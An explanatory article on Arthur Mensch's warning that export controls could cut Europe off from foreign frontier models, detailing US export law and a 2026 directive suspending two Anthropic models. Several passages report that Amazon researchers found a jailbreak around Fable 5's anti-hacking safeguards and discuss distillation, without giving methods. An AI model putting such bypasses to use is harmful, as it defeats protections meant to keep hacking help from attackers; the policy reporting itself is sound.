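# Arthur Mensch's warning that export controls could cut Europe off from US and Chinese AI models

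## What did Arthur Mensch say in Berlin?

Arthur Mensch is a co-founder and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 2 November 2026 he told the German government's digital summit in Berlin that Europe could lose access to the best American and Chinese models. He argued that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war, and that states restrict weapons exports. The US government had already done something close to this on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department order (the June directive) barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models made by the US company Anthropic.

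Whether a government can take a model away from its users depends largely on where the model is stored. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. This is called API (application programming interface) access, and a provider can end it overnight for one customer or a whole country. Other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A copy already on a server in Stuttgart will keep working whatever the US or Chinese government later decides, but the developer has no obligation to publish the next version.

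Mensch's warning concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company that keeps an old model falls behind the frontier as better ones appear. Training and running frontier models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to foreigners, without a licence. A cut-off is the loss of European access to a foreign model by government order. The term does not cover price rises or a company's own decision to leave the European market.

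### The argument

The account of the speech comes from a report by the German news agency dpa, published by dpa-AFX as *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) ("AI as a weapon of war?") and on the trade site it-daily as *Mistral-Chef* (Löw, 2026). The report quotes Mensch directly only a few times and gives the rest in indirect speech, so the order of his argument is clearer than his exact wording.

Mensch argued that AI increasingly counts as a weapon of war. "That means they fall under export controls," he said of the models. As a result, he said, suppliers could no longer deliver the next generation of models from the United States or China to Europe. He concluded that leaving the development of large language models to those two countries would be a dangerous mistake and that Europe had to be able to produce its own.

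In the dpa report, Mensch does not name any government that has classed AI as a weapon, or any statute under which one might. The reporter supplies the explanation, citing the "dual-use" potential of advanced AI, since the same systems that serve businesses can also improve an army's picture of the battlefield, automate cyberattacks and steer autonomous weapons. Export law generally treats dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, separately from weapons. A government could therefore require a licence for a model without calling it a weapon, so Mensch's opening claim is stronger than it has to be to support his argument.

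The reporter's example of existing controls is that Washington strictly limits or forbids the export of high-performance AI chips and modern chipmaking technology to China. These controls are evidence that the US government treats AI as a strategic matter, but they support Mensch's warning less than they seem to, because they cover hardware and target a rival, whereas he was talking about allies' use of models. The June directive is a much closer precedent, but the dpa report leaves it out.

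Mensch spoke of the next generation of models. He did not say that European companies would lose the ones they use now, and dpa reports neither a date nor a probability. It is hard to tell from the German how sure he was. The report paraphrases him as saying, without qualification, that deliveries to Europe would no longer be possible. The introduction on it-daily is more cautious and says that European firms "could" soon be cut off. The cautious version is easier to defend, because a government with the legal power to stop exports may not decide to use it against Europe.

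Mensch also made an argument for European models that applies even without export controls. He said that whoever does not own the technology becomes dependent on foreign suppliers whose power keeps growing. Such suppliers can raise prices or change their terms without any government action.

Mensch's remedy was a European "model factory", which he called "absolutely critical". It would make reasoning models and world models. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics, programming and planning. World models learn to predict how a physical scene or process develops, and are used in robots, vehicles and factories.

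Mensch told the summit that this was a massive industrial undertaking, comparable to building civil nuclear power, rather than just a software problem. He said Europe had excellent talent and a strong industrial base but had to mobilise more capital to build the necessary compute. France, his home country, decided on its large reactor programme in 1974, after the oil shock had exposed its reliance on imported fuel, and the state drove the construction. The comparison fits the scale of the spending and the motive of escaping a foreign supplier, but it fits less well on time. A reactor produces electricity for decades, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so Europe would need new money for each generation of models.

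Two other executives spoke about world models at the summit. Tanja Rückert, the digital chief of the engineering group Bosch, said that Europe should build on its strengths in industrial applications, and saw the opportunity in world models trained on real data from factories and vehicles. Competitors cannot simply collect such data from the internet, and she expected the data to give Europe a decisive advantage in safe and reliable industrial AI. Robin Rombach, co-founder and chief executive of Black Forest Labs, a German start-up known for image-generating models, considered visual world models crucial for robotics because they learn intuitive physics, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

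In dpa's account, neither of them discussed export controls. They agreed with Mensch about world models, where Europe has something that others lack. But a model that predicts the behaviour of a production line does not write software or summarise contracts, which is the sort of work companies use American frontier models for. Rückert's advice is about where Europe might win, and it offers little to a firm that has just lost its coding assistant.

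### The summit and its idea of sovereignty

The digital summit is a German federal government conference, and the digital ministry ran the 2026 edition on 2 and 3 November. Knauth (2026), in *Friedrich Merz News*, reported that the ministry expected more than 1,000 guests, including digital ministers from Europe and Canada and European Commission representatives. The motto was "Shaping AI: safe, sovereign, competitive". Menhard (2026), in *KI-Torschlusspanik*, reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in his opening speech that AI could be Germany's "comeback" if the country committed to it fully. She also found that the organisers had moved critical voices from civil society to side events or had not invited them at all. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights group, told Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, that a summit almost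 entirely about AI left too little room for questions such as whether people can reach a public office online and keep their privacy.

The word in the motto most relevant to Mensch's speech was "sovereign", which people at these events use in different senses. At its simplest, AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or bloc to keep using and developing AI without another state's permission. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has a stricter definition, presented in Zensus (2026), *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität*. It requires substantial capabilities of one's own in key technologies, the freedom to decide which foreign countries to buy from, and no one-sided dependence on particular foreign sources. Wildberger had said a year earlier, at a Berlin summit on European digital sovereignty, that having a real choice was the core of the matter, according to heise online's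 *European Digital Summit*.

Mensch described a case in which Europe loses both its American and its Chinese suppliers. Having a choice of foreign suppliers protects a buyer when one drops out and another remains. If Mensch is right, a government that has split its purchases between the two countries has gained very little, and only the part of Bitkom's definition about home-grown capabilities still helps.

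Chancellor Friedrich Merz, speaking on the same day as Mensch, went further. *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, quotes him as saying, "Only if we are leaders can we be sovereign." The Zentrum, an advocacy group, was unimpressed, because Merz also said that to stay competitive, German companies would have to rely on foreign models until domestic ones were ready. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, describes the same double strategy of using US frontier models first and German ones later, and sees it as a retreat from the independence that Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had promoted in 2025.

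Mensch's speech conflicts with the German policy of using American models "until ours are ready." That policy depends on several more generations of American models, which do not exist yet and which Mensch expects export controls to block. It is sensible only if access lasts until the replacements are ready.

The government had some answers to the problem of dependence. Merz announced more AI infrastructure and computing capacity in Germany, according to *Digitalgipfel* (2026), a news report from the first day. Euronews' *Merz* (2026) notes that he also appealed for cooperation with "like-minded" partners. He pointed to the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada. Menhard reports that the summit programme presented the Canadian developer Cohere's purchase of the German start-up Aleph Alpha as part of that alliance. A Canadian supplier is at least outside the two countries Mensch warned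 about. But Leisegang observes that the German government spends a fraction of what US companies invest in AI development.

The summit also produced a report from an AI task force of government working groups that first met in July. The report, published on the day of Mensch's speech, covers frontier AI among other subjects. According to Leisegang, the task force says Germany must take the main decisions within 18 months or fall behind in the global race. Mensch also called for haste, but because he feared Europe could be locked out of US and Chinese models.

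### Mistral and its interest in the warning

Mensch was a researcher at Google DeepMind before he founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September, with open weights and a licence that allows commercial use. The model made Mistral well known among developers. Mistral has since published the weights of many other models and kept some for paying customers. Its revenue comes from businesses and public bodies, which pay for API access, a chat assistant, and help adapting models and running them on their own servers.

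The dpa report calls Mistral the largest European AI company. Its investors include the French public bank Bpifrance, the US venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, and the US chip designer Nvidia. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

Mistral benefits from the fear of a cut-off even if none comes. Customers who worry that Washington might switch off a service have a reason to buy a model they can run in their own data centres, an option that Mistral sells and its main US rivals do not offer for their best models. An actual cut-off would remove those rivals from Mistral's home market. The capital Mensch asked for in Berlin would go into the industry in which his company is the European leader. Mistral has already benefited, gaining attention and investor interest after the June directive.

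Mensch's commercial interest doesn't make his warning false. He trains large models for a living and has good reason to follow what governments may do to his competitors. His interest matters most where listeners have to take his word, especially on how likely a cut-off is. Anyone can independently check what the law allows and what the US government did in June.

Mensch had been giving similar warnings for some time. At London Tech Week in 2025, he spoke of dependence in terms of who holds "the keys". On 12 May 2026, he told a hearing of the French National Assembly that Europe had two years to act. Both statements came before the June directive, so he did not invent the warning to exploit it, although Mistral already had the same products to sell. He returned to the theme in an interview with the US broadcaster CNBC in September and in an essay published in October. The two years he gave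 the French deputies and the German task force's 18 months both end in May 2028.

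## How can a government stop the export of an AI model?

Countries that make arms generally have two export control lists, one for weapons and other military goods and another for dual-use items, often with a different ministry in charge of each. Mensch tied export controls to weapons, but exporters may need a licence for items on either list. A government can sometimes demand a licence without relying on a list, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June.

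### Weapons lists and dual-use lists

The US State Department keeps the weapons list, called the Munitions List. Its 21 categories run from firearms to spacecraft and include software directly related to the equipment on the list. The categories mostly describe things designed for military use, so the list would cover a model trained to guide a missile but not a general-purpose chatbot, even if military officers used it every day.

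Germany's Kriegswaffenliste, its list of war weapons, is narrower still. It is an annex to the War Weapons Control Act of 1961, which covers objects, substances and organisms. It lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and conventional arms such as missiles, combat aircraft, warships and tanks. An AI model, which is a file of numbers, does not fit well among them. Germany's wider list of military goods does include software, but again only software for military equipment.

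No government seems to have put general-purpose models on a weapons list. The US government has written export controls for AI models twice, in January 2025 and June 2026, both times using the Commerce Department's powers over dual-use goods. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, called the June directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mensch may be right about how officials increasingly think of AI, but the legal lists don't match his description.

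The US has put ordinary software on a weapons list, though. Until 1996 it kept strong encryption on the Munitions List, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating the programmer Philip Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet. The Clinton administration then moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list, which let it keep restricting exports without classifying products such as web browsers as munitions.

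That dual-use list is the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS gives each item a classification number with technical specifications and licence requirements, as the think tank IAPS explains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the number 3A090. Goods that the bureau regulates but does not list go into a residual category, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

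The European Union's equivalent is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The European Commission's 2025 revision added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment, but not language models. Article 4 lets a national authority require a licence for an unlisted item, for instance because it may end up with the army of a country under an arms embargo. These rules affect Mistral's sales abroad, but exports of American models to Germany depend on US law.

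### What counts as an export

An engineer at a machine-tool company in Augsburg might want to use an American model to help write control software. The US government's power to block this under export law depends on how the engineer gets access to the model.

If the developer copies the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt and the engineer's requests go there, the developer has exported software or technology from the United States, even if the file travelled by cable and the developer owns the data centre. The US list has no entry for model weights today, so the developer would normally need no licence to send them to Germany. But BIS has the power to require one, and its authority still applies to the weights once they are in Germany. Sending them on from Frankfurt to São Paulo would be a "reexport", and handing them to another German company could be an "in-country transfer".

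Open weights can be downloaded from the US to Europe without a licence from BIS, because US export rules exclude published software and technology. "Published" roughly means that anyone can obtain the material and pass it on without restriction. EU law has a similar exclusion for software in the public domain. Some open-weight models come with terms that limit who may use them or for what, and a government lawyer could argue that those models are not fully public. That argument would be hard to make for a model under a permissive licence.

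The law is least settled for API access, which is how the best American models usually reach European companies. When an engineer in Augsburg sends a request to a server in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia.

For years BIS held that this kind of service is not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three BIS opinions on cloud computing. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it and send abroad. In 2011 it added that such a company does not need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the engineer's case, it concluded that a provider does not export a program when customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' lawyers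 caution that each opinion dealt with particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Still, an industry relied on them as it grew, and a company selling access to a language model had good reason to think it was not exporting anything.

The contents of the messages can be exports even if access to the model is not. If the engineer pastes the design of a controlled machine tool into a request, the company has sent technology out of the EU and may need a European licence. The model's answer might be an American export if it explains how to build a controlled item.

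### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US has tried once to control frontier models by adding them to its list of export-controlled items. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

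The text of the entry refers to "parameters", which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains as any value learned during training, in other words the weights. Operations are the individual calculations that training takes, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Developers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, therefore takes

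6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text the total is 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would have needed no licence under this entry.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the model with 500 billion parameters used 50 billion for each token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, far below the threshold. The amount of calculation used to train a model is also only a rough guide to what it can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time.

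Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send closed weights to any country, including close allies. BIS argued that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that some risk remained even with a vetted customer in an allied country.

BIS made a licence exception for 18 partner countries, which let companies there receive controlled chips and weights without applying case by case if they met certain conditions. Ten of the 18 were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were outside this top tier. The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the Berlin subsidiary of a Warsaw company would not have qualified. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were in the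 bottom tier, for which BIS would by default refuse licences for advanced chips.

The rule required no licence for open weights, and BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on API access. The bureau wanted to keep the weights of the best models in secure places while people elsewhere kept using them over the internet. Our engineer in Augsburg would have noticed almost no change. The most ambitious model control the US had written was thus designed to avoid the kind of cut-off Mensch described, but it showed that the US government might want a say in where weights go, even among allies.

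Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, the law firm Pillsbury notes. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A replacement has been slow to appear. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule, including its entry for model weights, remained in the regulations without effect until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

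### A letter to one company

In June the Commerce Department left the entry dormant and wrote to Anthropic instead. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the government confidentially informs a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and the requirement can apply at once. The legal site Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips.

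Applying the same tool to a model, and worldwide, was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

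Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but they could find no precedent for turning a provision about certain countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person. The requirement covers even the engineer in Augsburg, who does not work for Russian military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

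The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To cover them, Commerce needed the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a German colleague, the law treats this as an export to Germany, unless the colleague has become a US citizen or permanent resident. This applies only if the company has "released" the technology, and the essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that answering someone's questions with a model does not release the model. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's replies but not its weights, architecture or source code.

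Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If customers can extract much of a model's ability through an API, access becomes harder to distinguish from possession. The essay replies with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

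The analogy works well for a German in San Francisco but less well for one in Augsburg, because sending object code abroad is an export. Even so, the government would have to identify something other than text that Anthropic sends to Augsburg. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the essay cites, has suggested that the text itself could be controlled technology when it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. That theory would cover some answers, such as working attack code, but Commerce imposed its licence requirement on the models as a whole.

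The government's position could also put Fable 5 outside the regulations. If giving someone API access releases the model, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up. That makes it look like published software, which the regulations don't cover. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this exclusion as a plausible defense for Anthropic. It would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only a restricted group could use, and it does not fit Fable 5 perfectly, because Anthropic had never let customers copy the model. Still, the argument shows how poorly rules written for shipments and blueprints suit a service.

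All this suggests that the directive had a weak legal basis, but a company that receives such a letter can't easily wait for a court to agree. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry up to 20 years in prison. The act also exempts the department's decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies' actions, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, filed a suit along these lines on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

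Washington might instead have used sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which plainly covers services. The Treasury already uses it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. The essay argues that the law is a worse fit, however, because it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The president would also have to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, which is harder to do for Germany than for Russia.

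### Rules and bills in late 2026

With the June controls lifted and the entry for weights gone, the United States has no published export control aimed at AI models, but it could still restrict them with another letter. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and said it was not intended to create a mandatory licence for releasing them. That disclaimer, which the Center for American Progress quotes, applies only to that section of the order and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law. The think tank argues that the administration's actions together amount to a de facto licensing system.

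The rule that removed the entry for weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world may now need a licence if it provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could therefore affect a German cloud provider with large Chinese customers, but not a German company that only uses an American model.

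Under this rule, BIS requires a licence to send the chips to such a data centre or to change what they do once they are there. Because the requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is itself an export, as Commerce had in effect claimed about Anthropic's models five months earlier.

Congress may settle the point with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access over the internet to an item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors were thinking of Chinese companies renting chips, but if the item is model weights on a server in Virginia, the definition describes the engineer's API access almost exactly. According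 to IAPS, the House text appears to cover software delivered as a service, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American models.

The Senate version is much narrower, covering only rented computing infrastructure and only customers tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers train and run models, but this wouldn't change the list of countries. The House bill could therefore affect an engineer in Germany, though BIS would first have to write the controls, while the Senate bill would not. The House bill had still not gone beyond the House when Tang (2026) reported on it in mid-November in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

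The bill is also relevant to the argument about June. Mayer Brown's lawyers take it as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks power over remote access today, since otherwise a new law would be unnecessary. A defender of the directive could answer that legislators often clarify powers an agency already has, but Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. It is difficult to see why BIS would have that authority over remote use of models if it lacks it for chips.

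Other proposals would reach models more directly. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a 2024 bill that would have given BIS explicit authority over exports of certain AI systems. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that BIS could also act without waiting for Congress, by creating a new entry in a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent place on the Commerce Control List. Developers would then at least know in advance which abilities worry the government. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration in August for this kind of clarity, including which legal authority it intends to use and what it will do to avoid disrupting allied users. They want Congress to write the rules into a statute.

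A government can also cut Europeans off from a model without using export law. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order would cut off the engineer in Augsburg, but it would also switch off a hosted model for Americans, so a president would have less reason to use it as leverage against Europe.

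## What happened when the US barred foreigners from two Anthropic models?

The directive was in force from 12 to 30 June 2026. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for it in August.

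### Before the order

The Trump administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes a quarrel over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

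A second dispute was over who abroad was getting Mythos. Anthropic says its Mythos models find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the first of these models to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon added about 40 American software companies and later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

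According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. So at least part of the US government was worried about foreign access to these models before anyone had found a fault in Fable's safeguards.

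Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has filters that block most cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

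### Friday, 12 June

The events began with a complaint from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with hacking. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and at their suggestion he told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

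The two sides disagree about how Friday began. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. (4 a.m. Saturday in Berlin), users had lost access to Fable 5.

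In his letter, Lutnick demanded a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which had favoured some allies, his letter made no distinction between Germany and Russia.

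Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud division, which resells Anthropic's models, said it had been asked to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere.

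Americans lost access to the models too, only because Anthropic wasn't checking its customers' citizenship, and this probably helped Europe. American companies wanted Fable back as much as German ones did. If Anthropic had been checking, it could have kept serving Americans, and the people with the most influence in Washington would have had much less reason to complain. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected that customers would have to prove their citizenship in future.

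### The government's reason

Lutnick named his legal grounds but didn't say what danger the two models posed. Anthropic wrote that it had learned only verbally that the concern was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the fullest public explanation in those first days. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials complained about the company's attitude, including one whose remark to Axios became the title of its article, *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

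Anthropic objected, saying the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible at present, so if the government recalled every model with a fault of this size, no developer could release anything new. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

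*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested its factual claim by giving eight other models the most serious task in Amazon's report. All eight completed it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners could still get this capability from China despite the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

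Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

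Kessler's answer fits poorly with what Anthropic had published two weeks earlier. The company said that researchers from the same centre had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have thought differently on 12 June, and the government has not published an assessment that would confirm or contradict Anthropic's account.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the specific fault, though mostly on its own evidence. The government's broader fear was more reasonable. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then began selling the same model behind filters it admitted were imperfect. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you. His remark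 resembles Mensch's claim that AI counts as a weapon of war.

The lawyers were less divided. Mayer Brown notes that this was the first time Commerce had classed a whole model as controlled technology, as opposed to the weights or code behind it. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, because American courts have treated published computer code as speech.

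### What European users lost

European customers had been using Fable 5 for less than four days when they lost access to it. Few of them can have built much on it by then, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. Birchall (2026) writes in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that the withheld technology is part of the daily operations of hundreds of thousands of businesses, which may be true of Anthropic's models in general but can't have been true of Fable 5.

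There seems to be no public estimate of how many Europeans used Fable 5. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers worldwide, according to Birchall, and the company says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, but neither figure measures European use of the model. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access. These users did lose access, but only to an improvement they had just received.

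The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, though to far fewer people. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders at international partners, who were using the model to find holes in their own systems. The German internet industry association eco warned in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) that the ban could harm cybersecurity, because such models help companies analyse weak points and detect attacks sooner. Nobody seems to have traced an actual breach to the weeks of the ban.

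It is unclear which European bodies had access to Mythos before the June order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that the order cut off. This looks wrong for ENISA, which seems to have lost only an offer of access. Anthropic had offered it the model after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but an ENISA official said at the time that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* likewise describes talks about the terms of future access.

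The ban therefore did little practical damage to most European companies, but it changed what executives thought possible. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that a US cut-off was an idea "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, similarly told Nolan that everyone had known about the dependence without having felt it.

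### Brussels, London and Evian

The European Commission responded on Sunday, 14 June. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, which he called a challenge many countries share. But he said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

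The complaint about discrimination was a fair reading of the order. But in practice neither Americans nor Europeans had access to the models at that point, and unequal treatment began only when Washington started to relax the controls.

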